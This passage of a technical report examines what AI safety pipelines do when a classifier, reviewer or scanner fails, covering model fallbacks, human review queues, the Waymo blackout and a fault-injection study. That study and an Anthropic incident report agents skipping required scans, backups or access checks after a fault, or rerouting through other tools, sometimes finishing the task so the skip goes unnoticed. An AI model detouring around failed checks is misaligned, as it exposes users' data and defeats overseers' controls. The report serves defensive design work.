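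The defaults differ between products. The table draws on the system card and Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

| Where the request comes from | Default after a flag | Sign of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | An Opus model answers in the same conversation | A notice, and a label with the model's name |
| API | The API blocks the request and no other model runs | A refusal, usually with a category |
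| API with fallback switched on | Another model answers if it is available | The model's name and a marker at the handoff |
| Some other Claude interfaces, at launch | An Opus model answers, and the user can't change this | An event in the session's record |

App users can turn off the setting "Switch models when a message is flagged". A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message and try Fable 5 again or send the same message to a less capable model. This helps users who would rather reword a question than get a weaker answer, for instance when a single word set off the classifier. As of October 2026, flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 5 and flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity went to Opus 4.8.

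### If the classifier itself fails

Anthropic's developer page and help article don't explain what happens to a request if one of Fable 5's classifiers crashes or times out. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which covers a similar arrangement for newer models, doesn't explain this either. On the API, the fallback runs only when a classifier declines a request. If the requested model is overloaded or has a server error, the developer receives that error and no other model runs. A classifier failure might be treated as a server error, or it might lead to a refusal or an unchecked answer.

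Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) state in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that automated safety checks run on every request. A failed classifier could therefore leave many people's requests without a verdict, whether they are asking for a soup recipe or about malware.

Anthropic does document this case for Claude Code's action classifier, a separate system. Claude Code denies an action if the server should have reviewed it but returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out.

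Several features of the Fable 5 design would work just as well when a detector returns no verdict. Users would still benefit from a notice, a label on the answer and the option to pause, and a record of every attempt would help whoever investigates the outage. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal to the developer rather than sending the request back to Fable 5 without its safeguards. The equivalent in an outage would be to withhold the answer.

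Choosing a fallback model also depends on a working classifier. Anthropic chooses the model by the flag's category, but a crashed classifier provides none, so the operator would need one fallback that is safe enough for every subject. That model would also need far more capacity. If 2% of requests normally switch, an outage that switches all of them multiplies the fallback's load by 50. Anthropic warns developers that fallbacks turn into refusals if the second model can't handle the volume, and few operators will pay for fifty times the capacity they normally use.

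The API also stores which model answered a conversation for about an hour and sends later messages straight to that model. This saves money after a flag, because Fable 5's classifiers would probably flag the same conversation again. After a ten-minute outage, though, this routing would keep people on the weaker model long after the detector recovers.

The weaker model may have detectors of its own. Anthropic runs classifiers that block harmful chemical and biological requests on all its recent frontier models. If Opus's classifiers share servers with Fable 5's, the same outage could disable both, and requests moved to Opus would still lack a verdict.

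### A restricted service

An operator can also keep the main model running but limit what it can do, so that an unchecked request can cause less harm.

Taking away tools is the mildest restriction. The chat assistant can still explain how to cancel an appointment, but it can't cancel one. This works well if the broken detector was meant to catch prompt injection, because hidden instructions to send an email do little harm when the model has no access to email. It doesn't stop the model from writing dangerous text. The restriction has to be enforced outside the model, because if the operator only instructs the model not to use its tools, a prompt injection can override that instruction. If the same program runs the detectors and removes the tools, one crash can disable both functions.

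*Approved sources only* means that the service stops writing answers and shows already reviewed passages, such as the official leaflet for a medicine. The facts stay reliable, but the user loses the explanation and has to work out which parts apply to them. The passages must appear word for word, because a summary by the model would be new text and would need the missing output check. Even a correct passage can mislead, as when a parent asks about a child's dose and the search finds the paragraph for adults. This fallback fails along with the detector if the search relies on the same supplier.

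A fixed text, such as the message with the crisis number, is the most dependable fallback but the least useful. The pipeline can't tailor it to the question, but it can choose a text based on the page where the user opened the chat, for example showing a pharmacist's number to anyone who came from the medicines section. Fixed texts mostly fail through neglect, as when nobody updates a changed phone number or translates the text from English. The app should store its own copy, because a copy on the failed system would be unavailable.

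A service can combine these restrictions with a backup detector. During an outage, the assistant might screen general questions with the backup, show only approved sources for questions about medicines, and send the fixed text for anything the backup flags.

### A delayed answer

The operator can store the request and answer it, with all the usual checks, once the detector is working again. This suits someone who wants a long report by tomorrow morning but is useless in an emergency. The operator also has to keep private messages longer than usual and needs a way to reach people who have closed the app.

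Very short delays are already common. For example, Anthropic says that Claude Code retries temporary server failures up to ten times, with growing pauses, before it shows an error.

Longer delays create a backlog, such as the 14,600 requests from the earlier 21-minute outage. When the detector comes back, it also has to handle new traffic, so only its spare capacity can reduce the backlog. The time to clear the backlog is the length of the outage divided by the spare capacity, measured as a share of normal traffic. A 21-minute outage therefore takes 105 minutes to clear with 20% spare capacity, or 42 minutes with 50%.

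After a repair, the pipeline should serve new requests before stored ones. If it served requests in order of arrival with 20% spare capacity, someone who opened the chat just after the repair would wait more than 17 minutes behind people who may have given up. Stored requests also need an expiry time, since waiting doesn't help an input that is too long for the detector.

### The case against fallbacks

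Amazon's engineers have argued against fallbacks because rarely used code tends to fail when it is needed. Suppose the chat assistant's backup detector sits idle for eight months. In that time its access key expires, a developer changes the format of the drafts, and traffic doubles. The backup is then used for the first time during an outage, under full load, while the people who could fix it are busy with the main detector. On this view, the operator should instead spend the money making the main detector more reliable.

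Experience so far suggests that a backup detector can be unavailable when it is needed. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, Claude Code's classifier requests can fail repeatedly until the customer's account has permission to call the classifier model. A team could discover that it lacks such a permission only when it first switches to its backup.

Anthropic's list of common mistakes with its API fallback includes several more. Developers forget to configure the fallback in their retry code, where requests are most likely to need it. The setting doesn't carry over to model calls that a tool makes. A shared on-off switch can get out of sync with the service and leave some requests without a fallback.

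A working fallback can hide an outage. At the rates in the table, the backup releases 125 more harmful answers a day than the main detector, or 875 if the outage goes unnoticed for a week. Anthropic notes that refusals return a status of 200, so monitoring based on error rates misses them. It advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to raise an alarm when the two numbers diverge. An operator with a backup detector should count its verdicts in the same way.

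These are good arguments against elaborate fallbacks, but a safety pipeline still needs a fallback of some kind. The code has to do something when a verdict is missing, and even an error page is a fallback, though a bad one. A more reliable main detector makes missing verdicts rarer but doesn't remove the need for a fallback. The arguments therefore mostly favour simple fallbacks, such as a fixed text stored in the app, over a chain of three detectors on three suppliers' servers.

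An operator can also use the fallback regularly. Fable 5's switch to Opus runs whenever a classifier flags something, so Anthropic would probably learn within minutes if it broke. A pipeline can run a backup detector regularly too, by sending it 1% of ordinary drafts, or 10,000 a day, without acting on its verdicts. An expired key would show up almost immediately, and the roughly 500 false alarms a day would be enough to measure the false-positive rate. But only about five of the 10,000 drafts would be harmful, too few to tell whether the backup still catches 70% of harmful drafts, so it also needs regular tests on stored examples. A 1% sample also doesn't test the backup under full load, so the operator can occasionally send it all the traffic for a few minutes while the main detector still makes the decisions.

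Letting both detectors block answers all the time would exercise the backup even more, but it would also block many more harmless answers. If the detectors' errors are independent, harmful answers released would fall from 25 a day to about 8, while harmless answers withheld would rise from 5,000 to nearly 55,000. Most operators would do better to act on the backup's verdicts only when the main detector fails, and to return the fixed text instead if the backup hasn't passed its tests in the past day.

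## Human review as a fallback

Many designs send a request to a person when the detectors can't settle it. A person can read a draft in context and take responsibility for the decision. But this fallback works only if enough reviewers are available and they judge well. A long queue makes good judgment harder because reviewers have less time for each case.

### How many reviewers it takes

In the earlier example of missed deadlines, about 39,400 of the chat assistant's daily requests lack a verdict. Suppose a reviewer decides 400 cases in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. The operator then needs 99 reviewers every day to review them all. If the pipeline sends them only the riskiest 5%, or 1,970 cases, five reviewers are enough. The other 37,430 users get a fixed text or some other fallback.

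Even 400 a day is optimistic. A 2,000-character answer has about 340 words, which take 85 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, not counting the time to read the question.

Five reviewers are also enough only on average. The 1,970 cases arrive at about 82 an hour around the clock, and each reviewer decides 50 an hour. With two people on each daytime shift and one at night, about 257 cases are waiting by morning, and the daytime shifts need 14 hours to clear them. A sixth reviewer, working nights, would prevent this backlog. The average wait would then be about two and a half minutes, which is already long for a chat. This estimate comes from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times vary a good deal.

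More careful review takes longer, which delays the other cases in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical analysis of people checking AI drafts, counts this delay as a downside of each extra minute of review. In the example, if two reviewers took 90 seconds per case instead of 72, they would decide 80 cases an hour while 82 arrived, and the queue would grow for as long as they worked at that pace.

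An outage is much worse because the cases arrive all at once. During the 21-minute failure in the earlier example, about 14,600 requests go without a verdict, which is more than 36 days' work for one reviewer. The riskiest 5% alone is about 730 cases, compared with the usual 29 in that time. Two reviewers would decide 35 of them before the detector recovered. They would then have time for only 18 of the remaining cases an hour alongside new ones, so the backlog would take about 39 hours to clear. To keep up during the failure, the operator would need 42 reviewers on duty at all hours, nearly all of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

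### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests and a backlog formed.

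Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests began to rise far above normal, and replies slowed. The cars wait for a reply, so some stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases. The total overstates the effect of the backlog because, as Waymo points out, it includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers.

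The delays affected emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The hotline should have bypassed the backlog, but it had its own queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a design for institutions that review large numbers of submissions, warns that a second queue forms when a special route for exceptional cases lacks its own capacity.

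Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio can work well when cars need help at different times, but a blackout causes many of them to request the same help at once. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars in operation, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, considered the blackout incident an "operational management failure" and apparently not a fault in the cars' software.

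Waymo's changes mostly reduce the number of confirmation requests from its cars. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context, so they need confirmation less often. It also has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. At the hearing, it described more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. The confirmation rules dated from Waymo's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages, so the company had some reason to trust them.

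Marking a region replaces hundreds of separate confirmations with one person's decision. In a detector outage, an on-call engineer could similarly decide once to send all general questions to the backup detector, so reviewers wouldn't have to read 730 drafts. But unlike a withheld chat answer, a stalled car can block an ambulance. The stalled cars also blocked one another, and a commentary from Stanford CIS suggests that clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if each request is handled independently. Chat requests rarely depend on each other in this way.

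### When the reviewers were missing

In early 2020, the pandemic left YouTube and Facebook without many of their human reviewers while their software kept running. The two companies' figures give some idea of what a service loses when reviewers are unavailable.

YouTube's software flags videos, and people normally check many of the flags. In an ordinary quarter, they find that millions of the flagged videos break no rule. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes what the company did with fewer reviewers available. It let the software remove more videos without a check and accepted more mistakes, rather than remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check and leave more harmful videos up.

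YouTube said it removed more than twice as many videos in the second quarter of 2020 as in the first, but the counts in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, 11.4 million and 6.1 million, show slightly less than a doubling. Removals more than tripled in violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy. Some of the removed videos were innocent dares and challenges.

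The number of appeals doubled, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%, so YouTube reinstated about four times as many videos on appeal. Creators appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, presumably the ones where they thought they had a good case, so the 50% success rate doesn't mean that half of all removals were wrong. But it does look high compared with a later quarter, for which Google's *Appeals* lists 72,301 reinstatements and 482,453 appeals, or about 15%.

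YouTube limited the damage in two ways. It generally didn't issue a strike (a mark against the creator's account) for a video that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident the video broke the rules. It also put extra staff on appeals, so reviewers spent more of their time on disputed removals.

The chat assistant could do the same. If it withheld all 39,400 answers and 3% of those users asked for a review, three reviewers could handle the 1,182 cases. But appeals only fix cases where the service wrongly withheld an answer, because users who wanted dangerous instructions and got them won't complain.

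Facebook sent its reviewers home in March 2020. Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020) reported that with fewer reviewers, the company acted on less suicide and self-injury content on both Facebook and Instagram, and on less child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram. On Facebook, the amount of suicide and self-injury content it acted on fell from 1.7 million pieces in the first quarter to 911,000 in the second (Facebook, 2020).

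The figures recovered as human review increased again. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) reports that in the third quarter Instagram acted on 1.3 million pieces of self-injury content, up from 277,400, and 1.0 million pieces of content involving child nudity and sexual exploitation, up from 481,000.

For hate speech, the number of pieces Facebook acted on rose instead, from 9.6 million in the first quarter to 22.5 million in the second, which the company attributed mainly to better automatic detection. The loss of reviewers therefore did the most damage in the categories where the software depended on them. Reviewers working from home also couldn't take over all of the work. In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Guy Rosen, the company's vice-president of integrity, explained that people couldn't review the most graphic material at home, with family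 members around them.

The drop in self-injury figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) gives 5 million pieces for the last quarter of 2019, so most of the decline came before the second quarter. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) reports that the company first filed some 2020 content under graphic violence and later moved it to self-injury, so the original count was too low. Removals also depend on how much people post. Still, Facebook blamed the shortage of reviewers, and the recovery on Instagram fits that explanation.

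### How well people judge

Claude Code can ask the user to approve an action or, in auto mode, leave the decision to a classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

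The testers refused 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the table's remaining cells follow from those numbers.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

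The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of the commands it blocked. Six is a small number, but the lower rate suggests that people and the classifier found the same commands difficult. Adding a human check would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943.

The testers also got worse over a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

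There are good reasons not to read these figures as a measure of human judgement in general:

- Anthropic sells the product that it tested, and it published the results in an announcement that made auto mode the default.
- The testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad command would have cost them nothing.
- They were trying to finish a coding task and the prompts interrupted them. A trained reviewer whose only job is to review might do much better.
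- Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for this test. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider safety claims.

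In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. A high rate is expected because most of the prompts are probably harmless, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People apparently pay attention when a question is infrequent and substantive. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

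*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides independent evidence from 290 reports of incidents with agents. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action went ahead without a prompt because of automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. Some reports fall into both groups. People chose to report these incidents, so the counts don't show how often review works.

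The earlier decision rule, with its chance of harm *p* and its losses *H* (from releasing a harmful answer) and *B* (from withholding a harmless one), shows how good a reviewer has to be. Suppose a reviewer approves every harmless answer and catches a share *c* of the harmful ones. The average loss per case is then *p*(1 − *c*)*H*. Withholding everything costs (1 − *p*)*B*, so review is better only if:

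*c* > 1 − (1 − *p*)*B*/(*pH*)

The table uses the same invented costs as before, with a 0.25% chance of harm.

| Route | *H* compared with *B* | Share of harmful answers a reviewer must catch |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 1,000 times | 60% |
| Questions about medicines | 10,000 times | 96% |

On the medicines route, a reviewer who caught only 13.6% of harmful answers would do about 22 times as much damage as withholding everything. A pharmacist with time to read should catch more, but a tired generalist might not. At a 0.25% chance of harm, a reviewer who decides 400 cases a day has to notice, on average, one harmful answer among 399 harmless ones. If the pipeline sends reviewers the cases most likely to be harmful, the chance of harm, *p*, is higher and they have to catch an even larger share.

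Operators can measure *c* by adding known harmful drafts to the queue. Ten a day would take 2.5% of a reviewer's time and make harmful drafts less rare, which may help the reviewer stay alert. Operators have to make sure that no planted draft can reach a user.

### What a usable queue needs

Reviewers can't read everything, so the pipeline has to prioritize cases for them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes a simple version of this that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built for coding agents before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

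The right review order depends on what happens to a case while it waits. Facebook ranks posts by how severe they are and how many people are seeing them, which makes sense because a post can do harm until somebody removes it. On a fail-open route, reviewers should likewise start with the largest *pH*. On a fail-closed route, the service has already withheld the answer, so a correct review helps only by releasing a harmless one. Reviewers should start with the people who most need an answer, such as a parent asking about tonight's dose. A request for help with a weapon may be the riskiest of the day, but reviewers can leave its answer withheld without spending time on it.

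Each case also needs a time limit and a default for when nobody responds. Waymo's cars had no such default for confirmation requests and waited in the road. In the chat assistant, a case might expire after ten minutes, and the user would then get the fixed text with a pharmacist's number. The default shouldn't be to release the answer, since anyone could then get an unchecked answer by asking when the reviewers were busy. Expired cases should leave the queue so reviewers don't spend the morning on conversations that ended overnight.

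The time limit determines how long the queue can usefully be. Two reviewers who together decide 100 cases an hour will get through about 16 in ten minutes, so the pipeline should turn away new cases when 16 are already waiting. In the 21-minute outage, reviewers would decide 35 cases and 16 would be waiting at the end. Roughly 680 of the 730 would go straight to the fixed text, which is better for those users than waiting ten minutes for the same message.

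*Flow-by-Flow* includes a simple formula for tracking the backlog:

*Q*ₜ₊₁ = max(0, *Q*ₜ + *A*ₜ − *K*)

Here *Q*ₜ is the review time the waiting cases still need, *A*ₜ is the time new cases need, and *K* is the time reviewers have in each period. Counting hours is better than counting cases because ten long contracts take more work than ten short replies. The design also gives each verified submitter an allowance per period. A chat service needs a similar allowance, or a single attacker could fill all 16 places with slow requests.

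Whether to send a case to a person should also depend on how busy the reviewers are. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a study of models that can pass questions to human experts, the penalty for passing on a question changes with the state of the experts' queue. A borderline question about vitamins may be worth a reviewer's time when the queue is short, but not when 15 people are waiting.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes another way to limit the queue. When reviewers are short of time, the system tolerates more classification errors and decides more cases itself. This keeps the queue stable, but a safety pipeline that did this during an outage would relax its standards when it had the least information. Sending the overflow to the fixed text avoids that.

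Finally, reviewers need enough information to decide. In the incident reports, approval prompts often showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be undone. A reviewer of chat answers needs the question, the draft, the relevant policy and a note of which detector failed. They also need any earlier messages that change the meaning, such as a mention of another medicine.

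Giving reviewers more context slows them down and exposes more of a private conversation. If the personal-data detector has failed, the draft may also contain someone's card number or address, so the operator has to decide beforehand which reviewers may see such cases.

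## When the failed check guards an agent's action

When a detector fails on a chat answer, the pipeline's code determines what happens next, and the model that wrote the answer receives no notice of the failure. An agent usually receives the error itself. If it calls a scanner before sending a file and the scanner is down, the error message comes back as text in its conversation, and the agent chooses its next step. It may try again, stop, or find a way to do what the user asked that skips the scan.

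Suppose a patient asks the chat assistant to forward a test result to a new clinic. The operator's procedure requires the assistant to scan the document for other patients' details, confirm that this user may share it, and then upload it. If the scanner times out, the assistant's upload and email tools still work. Code that fails closed inside the scanning step can't stop the assistant from using them, because the assistant has already left that step.

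Anthropic reports an incident from its own use of Claude Code. When the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Claude Code's classifier blocked this, and the user was asked what to do next. In that case an ordinary tool had failed and the check was working. If the check itself fails, there may be nothing left to stop the agent.

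### What agents did when a check failed

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested that case with fault injection, which means making a component fail on purpose and watching how the rest of the system responds. They gave agents working tools, written procedures and 12 tasks, four in each of three areas:

- Before changing or deleting a file, the agent had to keep a separate copy of the original.
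- Before uploading a file, it had to scan the contents and verify its authorisation.
- Before querying a database, it had to validate its access.

Ma and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, DeepSeek Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen Plus and Qwen Max. Each model attempted each task three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 756 runs. In the first condition, no faults occurred. In the second, faults occurred at random, and in the third, they affected the protective step, such as the backup or the scan. Ma and colleagues judged the runs by the resulting files, uploads and queries, since an agent's own report may be wrong.

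The table covers the 747 runs that ended normally. "Lost after a fault" means the agent encountered a fault and then carried out the sensitive step without the required protection.

| Condition | Runs | Protection lost for any reason | Protection lost after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 251 | 33.5% | None |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 9 runs (3.6%) |
| Targeted faults | 249 | 49.4% | 41 runs (16.5%) |

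Targeted faults raised the overall loss rate by about 16 percentage points compared with fault-free runs. This roughly matches the 16.5% in the last column, so the faults seem to account for nearly all of the increase. The gap between 41 and 9 is harder to interpret because random faults reached a protective step less often. Part of that gap therefore reflects how many agents met a failed check rather than how they behaved after meeting one.

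The most surprising result is the 33.5% in the first row, which means that in a third of the runs with nothing wrong, the agent skipped a protection that its task explicitly required. An operator with a perfectly reliable scanner would still have that problem, so graceful degradation can't solve it. Making the protection compulsory would deal with both kinds of loss.

In 39 of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault, the agent still finished the task. The user would have received the edited file or database result and had no reason to complain. An operator who monitors only task completion would count those 39 runs as successes.

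### Differences between models and tasks

Models varied widely around the average. Compared with fault-free runs, targeted faults raised the loss rate by 58.3 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 27.8 for GPT-4o mini and 22.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other four models showed no clear increase, though not always because they kept their protection. Neither DeepSeek Flash nor GPT-4.1 mini lost protection after a fault, so a test that counted only such losses would have given both a perfect score. But DeepSeek Flash kept its protection in all 36 targeted runs, while GPT-4.1 mini skipped it from the start in 25 of its 36 and never completed a task with protection in place.

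Agents lost protection after a targeted fault in 22.2% of database runs, 17.9% of uploads and 9.5% of file operations. The highest rate for a single task was 28.6% (6 of 21 runs), for uploading a bundle of files that the agent had derived from other files. A difference of one run would move that rate by almost 5 points, so the ranking of individual tasks could easily change in a larger study.

### Clearer error messages

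A developer might try to fix this with a clearer error message. An agent could reasonably take "unavailable" to mean that the scan doesn't matter much, but it should stop if the message makes clear that the scan failed. Ma and colleagues tested this in another 1,296 runs with four of the models, varying the wording, the number of failures and the evidence that came with the message.

The wording of the status made little difference overall. Agents lost protection after the fault in 43 of 143 runs when the status was an explicit failure, 44 of 143 when it was "incomplete" and 48 of 142 when it was "unknown". No wording was consistently safest across models.

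In some runs the host, the trusted software around the agent, also signed its evidence cryptographically so the agent could use a tool to confirm it was genuine. This helped DeepSeek Flash, which, with the "unknown" status, lost protection in 6 of 36 runs without the signature and in none with it. GPT-4o mini lost protection in about a third of runs with or without the signature. In 68 runs, an agent received authentic confirmation that the protection was not in place and went on planning the unprotected action.

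DeepSeek Flash had a perfect record in the first experiment, but those six losses came from the same model on the same tasks, with a vaguer failure message. So an operator shouldn't assume that the result of one clean test will hold under other conditions.

Some models lost protection more often when the protective service could fail more times. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost it in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once, 16 when it could fail twice and 20 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend, with 13, 10 and 11 losses. In the three-failure condition, only 11 of Qwen Plus's 36 runs encountered the fault, and all 11 lost protection, so its loss rate was 31% across all runs but 100% among those where the check failed. Four of the 11 went straight to the sensitive step, and the other seven inspected or prepared something first.

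Every loss followed a new response that the model wrote after receiving the failure message. Some agents send several tool calls at once and could issue an unprotected action before the error arrives, but that didn't cause these losses. The results show that a language model may not act on a "missing" verdict as reliably as ordinary code can.

### Holding the requirements outside the agent's plan

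Ma and colleagues propose a system called ARGUS, which doesn't rely on the agent to remember what it skipped. It works in five steps:

1. **The operator writes the requirements down where the agent can't change them.** They apply to effects, such as "a file leaves the organisation", and not to a particular tool or procedure. Switching from the upload tool to the email tool doesn't remove them if both tools pass through the system.
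2. **The system records evidence for one exact object.** A successful scan counts for this user, this file path, this destination and this version of the contents. The system identifies the version by its digest, a short code computed from the contents that changes if they do. Calling a protective tool isn't evidence by itself. For a file edit, the system checks that an identical copy of the original exists, whichever tool made it.
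3. **The system works out which requirements are still unmet.** If the scanner fails after the agent has obtained authorisation, the authorisation still counts and only the scan is outstanding.
4. **The agent can submit a new plan for a trial run.** For files and uploads, the system tries each step on copies, which catches mistakes in the order. Copying a file before editing it preserves the original, while copying it afterwards doesn't, although both plans contain the same two steps. A plan that passes gets an identifier that works once and only while nothing relevant has changed.
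5. **A gate checks everything again just before the action takes effect.** Approved plans and ordinary tool calls both have to pass it. If a requirement is unmet, the gate refuses the action and reports what is missing.

The third step has a compact definition. For an action *a* in state *s*, let *O*(*P*, *a*, *s*) be the requirements that the operator's rules *P* attach to it, and let *E* be the evidence so far. The unmet requirements are:

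*U* = { *o* in *O*(*P*, *a*, *s*) : *E* contains no valid evidence for *o* in state *s* }

The gate lets the action through only if *U* is empty. Every requirement starts out unmet and only valid evidence can remove it from *U*, so a crashed scanner leaves *U* unchanged. But *U* is also empty if the operator forgot to write any requirement for that kind of action. This is the same empty-list problem as in the Python example, and operators can avoid it by having the gate refuse any action that no rule covers.

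The failed scan would leave the test result with one unmet requirement. The chat assistant could use a second approved scanner and then upload the document. If it removed another patient's name after the scan, the document's digest would change, so the document would need a new scan. Emailing the document would also need a scan, because the requirement applies to any way of sending it out.

The gate also depends on information that can change or become unavailable. In a separate test with scripted actions and no language model, Ma and colleagues changed the authorisation between a plan's approval and its execution. For example, they revoked it, let it expire or narrowed its scope, and in some cases they made the authorisation service unavailable. A version of ARGUS that relied on the earlier approval rejected none of the 112 outdated actions. A version that checked again at execution rejected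 all 112 and still completed all 16 recoveries in which the authorisation remained valid.

Evidence this specific can be inconvenient. In the payment tests, changing a fee from 20 to 21 invalidated the approval, even though the new fee was within the permitted limit. Asking for approval again is probably right for payments, but applying the same precision to every field of a web form would trigger many new approval requests for changes that don't matter.

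### Blocking alone and blocking with guidance

A gate that only refuses can leave the user with nothing. Ma and colleagues measured this in a further 864 runs with four models. Half the runs had no faults, and in the other half the first three calls to the main protective service failed. They compared no defence, a gate that gave a generic refusal, and the same gate with trusted guidance on how to meet the requirement. All three setups had the same recovery tools, so the guidance added only information.

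Without a defence, agents usually finished their tasks, but often unsafely. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36 tasks that had faults, 19 of them with protection, and Qwen Plus completed 30 of the 36, only 7 of them with protection. The gate stopped the unsafe completions. The next table shows the effect of adding guidance.

| Model, with faults | Measure | Blocking only | Blocking with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
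| GPT-4o mini | Tasks completed | 9 of 35 (25.7%) | 21 of 33 (63.6%) |
| DeepSeek Flash | Tasks completed with protection | 28 of 36 (77.8%) | 35 of 35 (100%) |

In one task that joined database tables, blocking prevented an unsafe query but left the task unfinished. With guidance, the agent validated its access in an equivalent way and finished the task through a restricted, read-only view of the data.

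Guidance helped less with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which completed nearly every task with blocking alone, and with Qwen Plus, which improved only slightly. In a comparison of matched runs, the gain from guidance was 22.2 percentage points for DeepSeek Flash, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 36.1. The gain for GPT-4o mini was larger, at 30.6 points, but its interval reaches zero, so chance could explain it.

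Trial runs, the most elaborate part of ARGUS, probably contributed little to these gains. The system accepted only 23 trial plans in the whole experiment, and agents carried out 21 of them. An operator with limited time could start with the gate and a useful refusal message, such as "this file needs a scan, and the second scanner is available", and add trial runs later if agents still got stuck.

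The 576 runs with a gate had no losses of protection, while the 288 without one had 97. Ma and colleagues note that a correctly built gate should produce zero losses. The gate refuses any action that lacks the required evidence, and a loss means an action without the required protection. The result shows that they built the gate correctly for these tasks, but it doesn't show that an operator would think of every requirement, route every tool through the gate, or prevent changes in the instant between the last check and the action.

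The measurements of agent behaviour are also limited, because they cover only twelve task templates and several of the models come from series that first appeared in 2024 or 2025. Newer models might follow procedures more faithfully, or they might be better at finding ways around them. The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to another service, but the study found the behaviour in several models from different companies, which is enough reason to put the gate outside the model.

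### OpenAI's Codex

Deployed coding agents already have some of this structure. Codex runs commands inside a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an optional mode in which a second agent, instead of the user, reviews any action that would cross the sandbox's boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 without a review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

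If the reviewer were down, the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox could still go ahead. This is the restricted service from the discussion of fallbacks, with the advantage that nobody has to switch it on. Even when the reviewer is working, it doesn't examine most of what the agent does, so the sandbox has to be tight enough to limit the harm from unreviewed actions.

A denial comes with the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result through a workaround. The agent must then either continue with a "materially safer alternative" or stop and ask. This resembles blocking with guidance, but the instruction goes to the model, which could ignore it, as the agents in the fault-injection study ignored theirs. Enforcement therefore depends on reviewing the next attempt to cross the boundary as well.

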